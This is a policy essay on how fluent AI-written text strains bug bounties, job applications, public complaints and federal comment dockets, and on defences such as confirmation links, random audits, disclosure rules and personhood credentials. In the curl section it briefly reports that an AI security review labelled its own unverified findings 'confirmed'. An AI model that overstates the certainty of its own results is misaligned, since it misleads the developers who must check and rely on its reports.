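
### Invented flaws in curl

Curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and much other software relies on it. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, paying people who reported security flaws. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, according to LWN. Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty* puts the total paid at more than $100,000.

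The rewards made it worthwhile to send reports that were almost certainly wrong. If an invented flaw has a one in 1,000 chance of earning $10,000, reporting it is worth $10 on average to the sender, who may need only a minute to produce the report with a chatbot. A developer might spend hours confirming that the flaw does not exist. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought reporters labelled every flaw critical because they hoped for the top reward.

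In May 2025 Stenberg wrote that the project had still not received one valid security report made with AI's help. Willison's *40 posts tagged “slop”* quotes the announcement, in which Stenberg said the project was adding a question about AI use to its reporting form and would ban anyone who sent AI-generated junk. He added that the project would charge these people for wasting its time if it could.

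When asked whether they had used AI, three or four people answered honestly, and then reporters stopped admitting it. Bans achieved little because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Stenberg also shamed people publicly, which discouraged some but not enough.

The project stopped offering rewards in January 2026. In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the rewards for encouraging people to invent problems but still welcomed valid reports. This remedy was fairer to casual reporters than the CFPB's. An engineer who comes across a flaw can report it as easily as before and loses only the reward. People who search for flaws for a living lose more, and some will probably spend their time on software whose owners still pay.

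It is unclear whether reports became fewer or better after the rewards ended, but Stenberg did become more willing to let AI look for flaws. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, offered curl a review by Anthropic's latest model, and Stenberg accepted. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a post updated in May 2026, the review listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg was amused that the AI had labeled its own findings confirmed, since the developers still had to check them. But five claims from a review they had agreed to are far easier to check than a stream of reports from strangers hoping to be paid.

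AI can also spoil a report from someone who has found a real fault. Armin Ronacher, another programmer, complained in May 2026 about people who give a chatbot a problem they have observed and submit whatever it writes. The chatbot adds confident guesses about the cause, most of them wrong. Ronacher would rather receive the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened instead, and the exact error message. A short form asking for these facts saves the developer time, though it won't stop someone who is willing to invent an error message. It also helps people who write badly, because they no longer need a chatbot to make the report sound professional.

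### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Cover letters differ from complaints and bug reports because applicants compete for the same jobs. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for individual projects. According to Narayanan's summary, using AI raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, or 51%. That implies an increase from about 7 to about 10.5 callbacks per 100 applications.

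The study also looked at how closely letters were tailored to the job. Tailoring used to be a sign of real interest, but as AI made it easy, its correlation with callbacks fell by 51% (coincidentally the same figure as the rise in callbacks). The economist Judd Kessler says a tailored letter became "a prerequisite rather than a differentiator".

Employers responded by giving more weight to applicants' work history, which was sensible because a chatbot can't easily supply a record of completed projects. This also helps skilled programmers who write poor English, since AI can fix their letters and employers can judge their skill from past work. But it hurts newcomers with no history on the site, who can no longer stand out by spending an evening on a careful letter now that everyone else's looks the same.

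Better letters don't create more jobs, so the rise in callbacks is not a gain for applicants as a whole. At least some of the AI users' extra callbacks would probably otherwise have gone to other applicants, and most of the advantage would disappear if everyone used the tool.

### The case for wider access

The smaller numbers of complaints and applications in the past understated how many people had something to complain about or a benefit to claim. Schmitz and colleagues describe three burdens that keep people away from public services: working out the rules, completing the paperwork, and coping with the stress of dealing with officials repeatedly. AI can reduce all three. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, presumably because the app made problems easier to report.

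Some governments knowingly tolerate or even maintain these burdens because doing so keeps demand down. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on the share of eligible people who have claimed in the past. If AI helps the rest to apply, the department may face a flood of claims, all from people legally entitled to the money.

There is some evidence that AI reaches people whom earlier technology left behind. New tools usually spread first among the well educated, but Liang and colleagues estimated AI's share of complaint text at 19.9% in areas with fewer university graduates and 17.4% in areas with more. The pattern also held within cities. However, AI's share was lower in rural areas (10.9%) than in highly urban ones (18.2%). These figures are for areas rather than individuals, so the AI users in a less educated area may have been its better-educated residents.

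A similar change may be under way among people who sue in US federal courts without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (2026) searched their complaints for features typical of AI writing. After allowing for how often such features appeared before AI, it found an increase of 13.9% among complaints people wrote freely and 4.3% among those on standard forms. Many of these people presumably could not afford a lawyer, so without a chatbot they would often have had to write the complaint alone or not sue.

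In the German social courts, more people now challenge decisions that cost them money, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that their chances of success have improved. If a court has no more staff than before, everyone waits longer, including people who have never used a chatbot.

These are good reasons to hire staff or simplify procedures, but not to bring back the old obstacles. The argument for access is strongest when a valid request gives someone a legal right, such as to have a false debt corrected. Obstacles then deprive some people of what they are owed, probably those with the least time, money or confidence. The argument is weaker for jobs and grants, where one applicant's success means another's failure.

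Obstacles to submitting text are nevertheless the quickest response. Governments added them in 17% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. For example, Japanese authorities blocked some IP addresses from a consultation on energy. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, which would deter people on low incomes more than companies.

mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), from a British civic technology charity, describes ways to choose among requests that don't depend on how much effort people put in. Britain's information regulator gives priority to complaints whose resolution would benefit the public. The British Academy, which funds research, chooses partly at random among applications that score above a set level, so applicants gain little from polishing a proposal beyond that point. An agency can also publish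 its answer to one person's request for information, so that the next person doesn't have to ask. That works for information that many people want, but correcting one person's credit file does nothing for anyone else's.

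## What the cases share, where they differ, and which defences suit fluent, unique text

The four channels differ most in how long a defence took and in what the receiver may do with an unwanted message.

| | Email | Telephone | Search | Federal rulemaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years from first mass abuse to a defence with a measured effect | 9 (1994–2003) | About 30 (1991–2022), against one campaign | Over 10 (1990s–2011) | None yet against false names (2017–now) |
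| Who controls entry? | A few large providers | About 11,000 carriers | Mainly Google | Nobody, since agencies take comments from anyone |
| Can the receiver silently discard a message? | Yes | Often, since 2019 | Yes, by ranking it lower | No |
| Who suffers from a false positive? | Sender and recipient | Caller and the person called, sometimes in an emergency | The site's owner and searchers | The commenter, and the agency if a court strikes down the rule |
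| Does the sender need a reply or payment? | Usually | Usually | Usually, through visits or advertising | No |

The dates are rough. Congress legislated against automated calls in 1991, so the abuse must have started earlier. Google reported how many searches its 2011 update changed, not how much spam it removed. Counting from the start of a single campaign gives shorter times, about four years for the car warranty calls and two for content farms. False names on public comments have no proven defence.

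Nine years is not fast, but email then adapted more quickly than the other cases. Once filters were learning from users, they needed only a few reports to recognise a new misspelling. Robocall volume, by contrast, barely changed in the five years to 2025. Nobody knows whether the average inbox has become worse since ChatGPT was released.

### Why email adapted better

Financial incentives only partly explain why the defences differ. An email provider that lets in too much spam may lose users to a rival, while a telephone carrier earns money from the junk calls it connects, and a regulatory agency has no customers to lose. Yet despite their incentive, email providers took twenty years to require authentication, because the first to do so would have lost legitimate mail.

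Central control seems to help. Authentication finally spread when two companies large enough to dictate terms acted together, and one agency fixed the comment counter on Regulations.gov for everyone in about two months. But the first good spam filters spread from mailbox to mailbox without central control. Google has more control over its search results than any provider has over email, yet affiliate pages gradually returned after its updates.

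Legal duties are another possible explanation. Carriers long had to connect every call and agencies still have to consider every significant comment, whereas email providers could always throw mail away. But robocalls didn't fall sharply after the FCC let carriers block suspicious calls by default in 2019, which suggests the duty to connect calls wasn't the main obstacle. In rulemaking, the duty to consider comments explains why agencies keep junk, but not why they so rarely ask people whether they wrote the comments submitted in their names. GAO points out that the law doesn't require agencies to verify names, but its own auditors have emailed commenters to ask.

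Feedback is the explanation that fits best. An email user who presses "report spam" tells the provider within minutes that a particular message was unwanted. Someone who complains about a robocall can usually report only a fake number. A searcher who leaves a poor page can't tell Google which better page it displaced. People whose names appear on false comments usually don't find out, so an agency may go years without learning that anything was wrong.

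Four cases are too few to settle the matter, especially since the channel with the best feedback also had strong commercial incentives. A cleaner test would improve only an agency's feedback, for example by notifying people whenever a comment arrives in their name.

Email loses part of its advantage when spam is fluent and unique, because a spam report then helps to identify only the sender, the link and the account that collects the money.

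### Which defences needed copies or clumsy prose

The predictions below assume that messages are well written and that no two share much wording.

| Defence | Did it need repeated or clumsy text? | Prediction | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping near-duplicates | Yes | Works on form letters, but not on campaigns that rewrite every letter | Software that compares wording groups most letters from a known AI campaign |
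| Judging style | Yes | Gives useful estimates for a whole docket, but not safe verdicts on individuals | A detector wrongly flags under 0.1% of short human comments and keeps catching text from new models |
| Authentication | No | Stops forged domains and numbers as well as before | Forgeries get through more often when AI writes the text |
| Reputation | No | Matters more, to the benefit of established senders | Complaints about a sender stop predicting that sender's later behaviour |
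| Price | No | Deters senders with thin margins, but not sponsored campaigns | A small fee drives away sponsored campaigns but few ordinary people |
| Payment chokepoints | No | Hurt sellers, but not influence campaigns | Card companies manage to shut down a comment campaign |
| Liability for intermediaries | No | Works if clients must check for consent | Forgery stays as common after clients start paying for failing to check |
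| Discounting volume | No | Removes the reward for numbers only where the decision-maker is the real audience | Campaigns stop even though politicians and reporters still quote the totals |

Duplicate grouping and style detection are the only defences that examine the text itself, so fluent, unique text weakens them most. Brookings' 2023 essay *Robotic rulemaking* predicted that more varied comments would strain agencies' grouping software and delay rules. It also warned that if officials can't tell valid comments from malicious ones, they may start to assume that any comment could be fake and give all of them less weight. The law doesn't let an agency dismiss every comment on that ground, but an official could easily read them with less care.

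Reputation works without examining the text, but it shuts out newcomers. According to the O'Reilly essay, the most likely response to AI-written text is to rely more on reputation, but people might then read research papers only if the authors are at Harvard. Agencies already do something similar. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that they deal with huge numbers of comments by giving priority to sophisticated parties whose objections sound like the start of a lawsuit.

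### Grouping by argument instead of wording

The best evidence on how well language models can group comments by argument comes from Spangher and colleagues, who needed to match agencies' published answers with the comments they answered. Their method had four steps:

1. A language model breaks each comment into separate claims and each final rule into separate answers.
2. For each answer, a search program fetches the 500 claims that seem closest in meaning.
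3. A smaller model, trained on examples, scores each pair of answer and claim.
4. A stronger language model makes the final decision on every pair above a low score.

The net neutrality docket provided a test of the new method because the FCC had cited individual comments, which was unusual. Handan-Nader had already traced about 1,200 of those citations, and the new method found 88% of the same matches. People also checked 50 decisions from each of its eleven stages and judged 95% of them correct.

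Those are good results for research, but an agency would need better ones. The smaller model's accuracy varied greatly between agencies. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false matches, it scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on four agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration. It scored below 0.1 on six others, including the Food and Drug Administration, though each of those had at most 25 true matches to test it on. Only about 71% of the comments were usable after processing, partly because the software couldn't read some of the attached files. An agency that left out the rest, as a researcher can, might lose in court.

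Another weakness of AI filters, according to O'Reilly's essay, is that they may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the text if both are the same kind of model. Both could then treat a plausible but wrong engineering argument as sound. This matters less for grouping comments, which only requires recognising what each one argues, than for judging their quality. Agencies should therefore be much more willing to let a model group comments than to let it decide which ones deserve an answer.

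### Fees, limits and penalties

A charge of a few cents per comment would hardly have stopped the broadband industry in 2017, since it was already paying about 49 cents for each one.

Limits on speed are a milder way to make sending harder. According to Brookings, Regulations.gov let outside software submit up to 50 comments a minute or 500 an hour in 2023, and could cut off anyone who abused the service. At 500 an hour, software could still file 360,000 comments during a 30-day comment period. Such a limit keeps the website running but does little to protect the people who read the comments.

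Penalties might do more, because most large campaigns hire somebody to run them. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that New York's settlements required the lead generators to change their practices as well as pay. The attorney general also wanted advocacy groups to make sure they had valid consent, according to a press release reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2021). This second reform is more important, because a national trade association can't easily close and reopen under another name, as a lead generator can when it gets caught.

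Regulations.gov warns commenters that knowingly making false statements is a federal crime. The 2023 Brookings essay said its authors knew of nobody the government had prosecuted for a false comment. If the government never prosecutes, the warning is unlikely to deter anyone.

California's governor signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026. The law forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a person contacted or appeared before a government agency (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation". The law targets forgery, so it protects the wheelchair user who gets help from a chatbot.

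The law has two gaps. A client who avoids asking how a contractor got its names may not be acting "knowingly", and a similar gap protected the broadband companies in New York. The ban also covers only forgery that uses AI, so someone who pasted one form letter under 20,000 stolen names might have to be prosecuted under a different law.

The law lets agencies use certain AI detection tools too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of the bill, describes those tools as covering audio, images and video, so they may not help with written comments. The civil liberties groups Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill because they thought it created barriers to participation without doing much about fraud. They were responding to a version without the ban on false participation or the protection for personal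 use, both of which the committee then proposed to add. Their objection is weaker against the final law, although "ordinary participation" is vague enough to worry people who comment often.

### When numbers matter to someone else

Federal agencies can discount the volume of comments fairly easily because, as Marcum and Paine note, the law doesn't require them to consider it. Even a comment good enough for an agency to cite often doesn't change the rule. Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, summarised in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

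Many campaigns are probably trying to impress people such as members of Congress, reporters or their own supporters. If they cared only about persuading agency staff, they would presumably have stopped sending form letters long ago. An agency that ignores the totals does nothing to discourage these campaigns. Elected and appointed boards are freer than federal regulators to respond to public pressure, so discounting volume would have been harder for the air board in Southern California.

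As a compromise, Caputo suggests that agencies publish how much weight they give to different kinds of comments. Form letters could count as evidence that people care about an issue but not as independent technical evidence. That is sensible, provided the agency knows that the senders are real people.

### Confirming and auditing signatures

The cheapest proposal is to email every commenter a copy of the comment, with one button to confirm it and another to deny it. The deny button may be more valuable, because it would give agencies the quick feedback that email providers get from spam reports. If a contractor submitted a million comments from a stolen list, the agency might receive thousands of denials within days.

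The main objection to emailing commenters a confirmation link is that the law allows anonymous comments, and many people don't give an email address. An agency could answer this by making confirmation optional. It would still consider the arguments in unconfirmed comments but leave those comments out of any count of supporters. A link also wouldn't stop someone who invents commenters and gives them working mailboxes. The student who filed over 7.7 million comments in 2017 used throwaway addresses, and software could have clicked on every link.

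A random audit can catch some of what a link misses. GAO tried a version of this, sending a two-question survey to a random sample of people whose email addresses appeared on comments from ten agencies' rulemakings between 2013 and 2017. Depending on the agency, GAO estimated that 48% to 87% of the people whose addresses appeared had sent the comment, and that 5% to 30% had not. The margin of error was at most nine percentage points, much smaller than the South Coast air district could get from five replies.

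GAO published the results in September 2021, too late to influence any of the rules. At eight of the ten agencies, most comments had no email address, so the survey couldn't cover those comments. FedScoop reports that the two senators who had requested the work then called for more checks on commenters' identities. GAO recommended only that agencies describe the limits of their comment data, and all ten bodies that received the recommendations had complied by September 2023. Several now state on their websites that they don't verify who commenters are. This is honest, but it doesn't help people whose names contractors have stolen.

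An audit would have to finish before the agency decides on the rule. The strongest objection to an audit is that a call from the government about a critical comment could frighten people. Having GAO or another outside body make the calls would reduce this problem, as would choosing commenters at random, regardless of their position.

### Proving identity or personhood

Requiring everyone to prove their identity would make forgery much harder, but it would also exclude people. A nurse might not report that a hospital ignores a safety rule if the hospital could find out who wrote the comment. Others lack the right documents or don't trust the government with copies. Caputo proposes a lighter check that confirms only that a comment comes from a real person.

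A strict identity rule might also face a free-speech challenge. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. But in *Doe v. Reed* (2010), it held that states may generally disclose the names of people who sign referendum petitions. A public comment resembles a leaflet in some ways and a petition in others, so it isn't clear how a court would rule. An agency could probably avoid the challenge by making identification optional.

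Personhood credentials are an attempt to get the benefits of an identity check without the loss of privacy. *Personhood credentials* (2024) defines one as a digital certificate that its issuer believes the holder to be a real person who has not already received one from that issuer. It would work roughly like this:

1. You prove to an issuer, perhaps a government office, that you are a real person.
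2. The issuer checks that it hasn't given you a credential before, and gives you one.
3. When you comment, the website asks for proof that you hold a credential.
4. Your device supplies the proof without revealing your name.

A website could then accept one confirmed comment per credential. This would stop a student with a program from posing as millions of people, no matter how well the program wrote.

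The first step is difficult because the issuer still has to establish that each person is real and hasn't already enrolled. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a paper on how to design such systems, describes one that uses the pattern of the iris. Many people would refuse to have their eyes scanned to comment on a water regulation. The limit is also one credential per issuer, so someone who enrols with five issuers could comment five times unless the agency accepts credentials from only one. People can lend or sell their credentials too. At 49 cents a comment, a campaign could offer students a few dollars each to use their credentials on a handful of rules.

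None of these checks would expose real people who sign a letter they haven't read. They shouldn't, because signing a letter that somebody else wrote is legal and often sincere. A member of a truckers' association may know little about a proposed rule but reasonably trust the association's view of it. An agency can at most make clear who organised the letter.

### Disclosure and opinion panels

An agency could require any firm that submits comments for other people to name its client, explain how it recruited the signers, and keep records of when and how each person agreed. Such records helped expose the false letters sent to Texas legislators. The agency could also ask whether AI wrote the letters, but the answer would matter less.

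A dishonest firm could invent its records, though convincing records are harder to fake than a list of names, and an audit could compare them with what the signers say. The more serious objection is that small groups, such as a neighbourhood association collecting 60 signatures, would have to do the same paperwork as large ones. Applying the rule only to campaigns of more than perhaps 1,000 comments would exempt most small groups. But vendors would then be tempted to split a campaign among shell companies, so the rule would need to count all comments paid for by the same client.

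An agency that wants to know what the public thinks would do better to ask a representative panel than to count comments. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a result within about three percentage points of the figure for the whole population, if those who respond are typical of everyone else. AI-written letters don't affect the result, because the agency chooses whom to ask. The agency could also give the panel a balanced briefing and time to discuss it, so that members aren't reacting to a technical proposal they have just heard of.

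A panel costs far more than a web form, and it may include nobody who knows how the rule would work in practice. If one adult in 10,000 runs a small airport, a panel of 1,000 will probably not include any of them. A panel could replace the comment total as a measure of opinion, but not the comments themselves. It would also be unnecessary for most rules, which attract little interest and depend on technical questions. A panel makes most sense when a statute requires the agency to weigh values.

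### A docket of 20,000 different comments

Suppose an agency receives 20,000 fluent comments, each worded differently and submitted with an email address. Software that compares wording finds no groups of similar comments. Unknown to the agency, 12,000 come from real people who agreed to comment, some with a chatbot's help. Another 5,000 use the names and addresses of real people who know nothing about it, and 3,000 use invented names and mailboxes that a forger controls.

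The agency emails everyone a link. Assume that 70% of the people who agreed confirm their comments and the rest don't answer. Of the people whose names the forger stole, 30% deny the comment, 2% confirm it by mistake and the rest ignore the email. The forger's software confirms every comment from an invented person.

| Who is behind the comments | Confirmed | Denied | No answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
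| Real people who agreed | 8,400 | 0 | 3,600 | 12,000 |
| Real people who did not agree | 100 | 1,500 | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| Invented people | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Total | 11,500 | 1,500 | 7,000 | 20,000 |

The agency sees only the bottom row. From the 1,500 denials, it can tell at once that somebody is forging comments, and if one vendor uploaded most of the denied comments, it can question that vendor first. But about 27% of the confirmed comments are false, compared with 40% of the whole docket. Discarding all unconfirmed comments would also remove 3,600 comments by people who did nothing wrong.

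Next the agency audits a random sample of 400 confirmed comments. Auditors look up each person's telephone number or postal address independently, because a forger would answer an email. On average the sample will contain about 292 people who agreed, 4 who didn't and 104 who don't exist. If 80% of the real people answer, the auditors will get about 234 confirmations and 3 denials, and will fail to reach the other 163.

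Based on those answers alone, between 58% and 99% of the confirmed comments could be genuine, because the missing 163 people might be invented or just hard to reach. The agency can narrow that range if it knows from earlier audits that about 80% of real people answer. The 234 confirmations then suggest that about 292 of the 400 are genuine. That is 73%, plus or minus about six points, or between 7,700 and 9,100 of the 11,500 confirmed comments. The true number in this example is 8,400.

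This estimate depends heavily on the response rate. If the agency wrongly assumed that only 70% of real people answer, it would estimate about 9,600 genuine comments. The first few audits would therefore be hard to interpret, and agencies would benefit from sharing their results. At half an hour per person, each audit of this size would take 200 hours.

Meanwhile a language model should sort all 20,000 comments by argument, including those whose supposed authors denied writing them, since a false name doesn't make an argument wrong. Reading every comment at six minutes each would take 2,000 hours. If the model produces 200 groups and staff read ten comments from each, the reading takes 200 hours. The audit brings the total to 400 hours, a fifth of the time needed to read every comment.

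The saving comes with a risk of missing important facts. Suppose 50 of the comments each contain an important fact that appears nowhere else, and the model overlooks 12% of them. That rate is a guess based on Spangher and colleagues' method, which found 88% of known matches. Six facts would then end up in groups where nobody is likely to read them. Reading another 1,000 comments at random would take 100 hours and have less than a one in three chance of finding any of the six.

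A second model might find most of the six missing facts. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, the two together would miss fewer than one of the 50 facts on average, but if both tended to miss the same facts, they could still miss all six.

The people who supplied the facts are better placed to notice when one is missing. The agency could publish its list of arguments before it finishes the rule, show each commenter which argument their comment was filed under, and allow two weeks for corrections. An airport manager who had reported that a device fails in extreme cold would have good reason to look, and could point out that "burden on small airports" doesn't cover it. Campaigns could flood the correction page too, so the agency should ask for one missing fact and where it appears in the original comment, which staff can check in a minute or two. If the fact would change the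 rule and only one person has reported it, staff should also phone that person and ask how they know.
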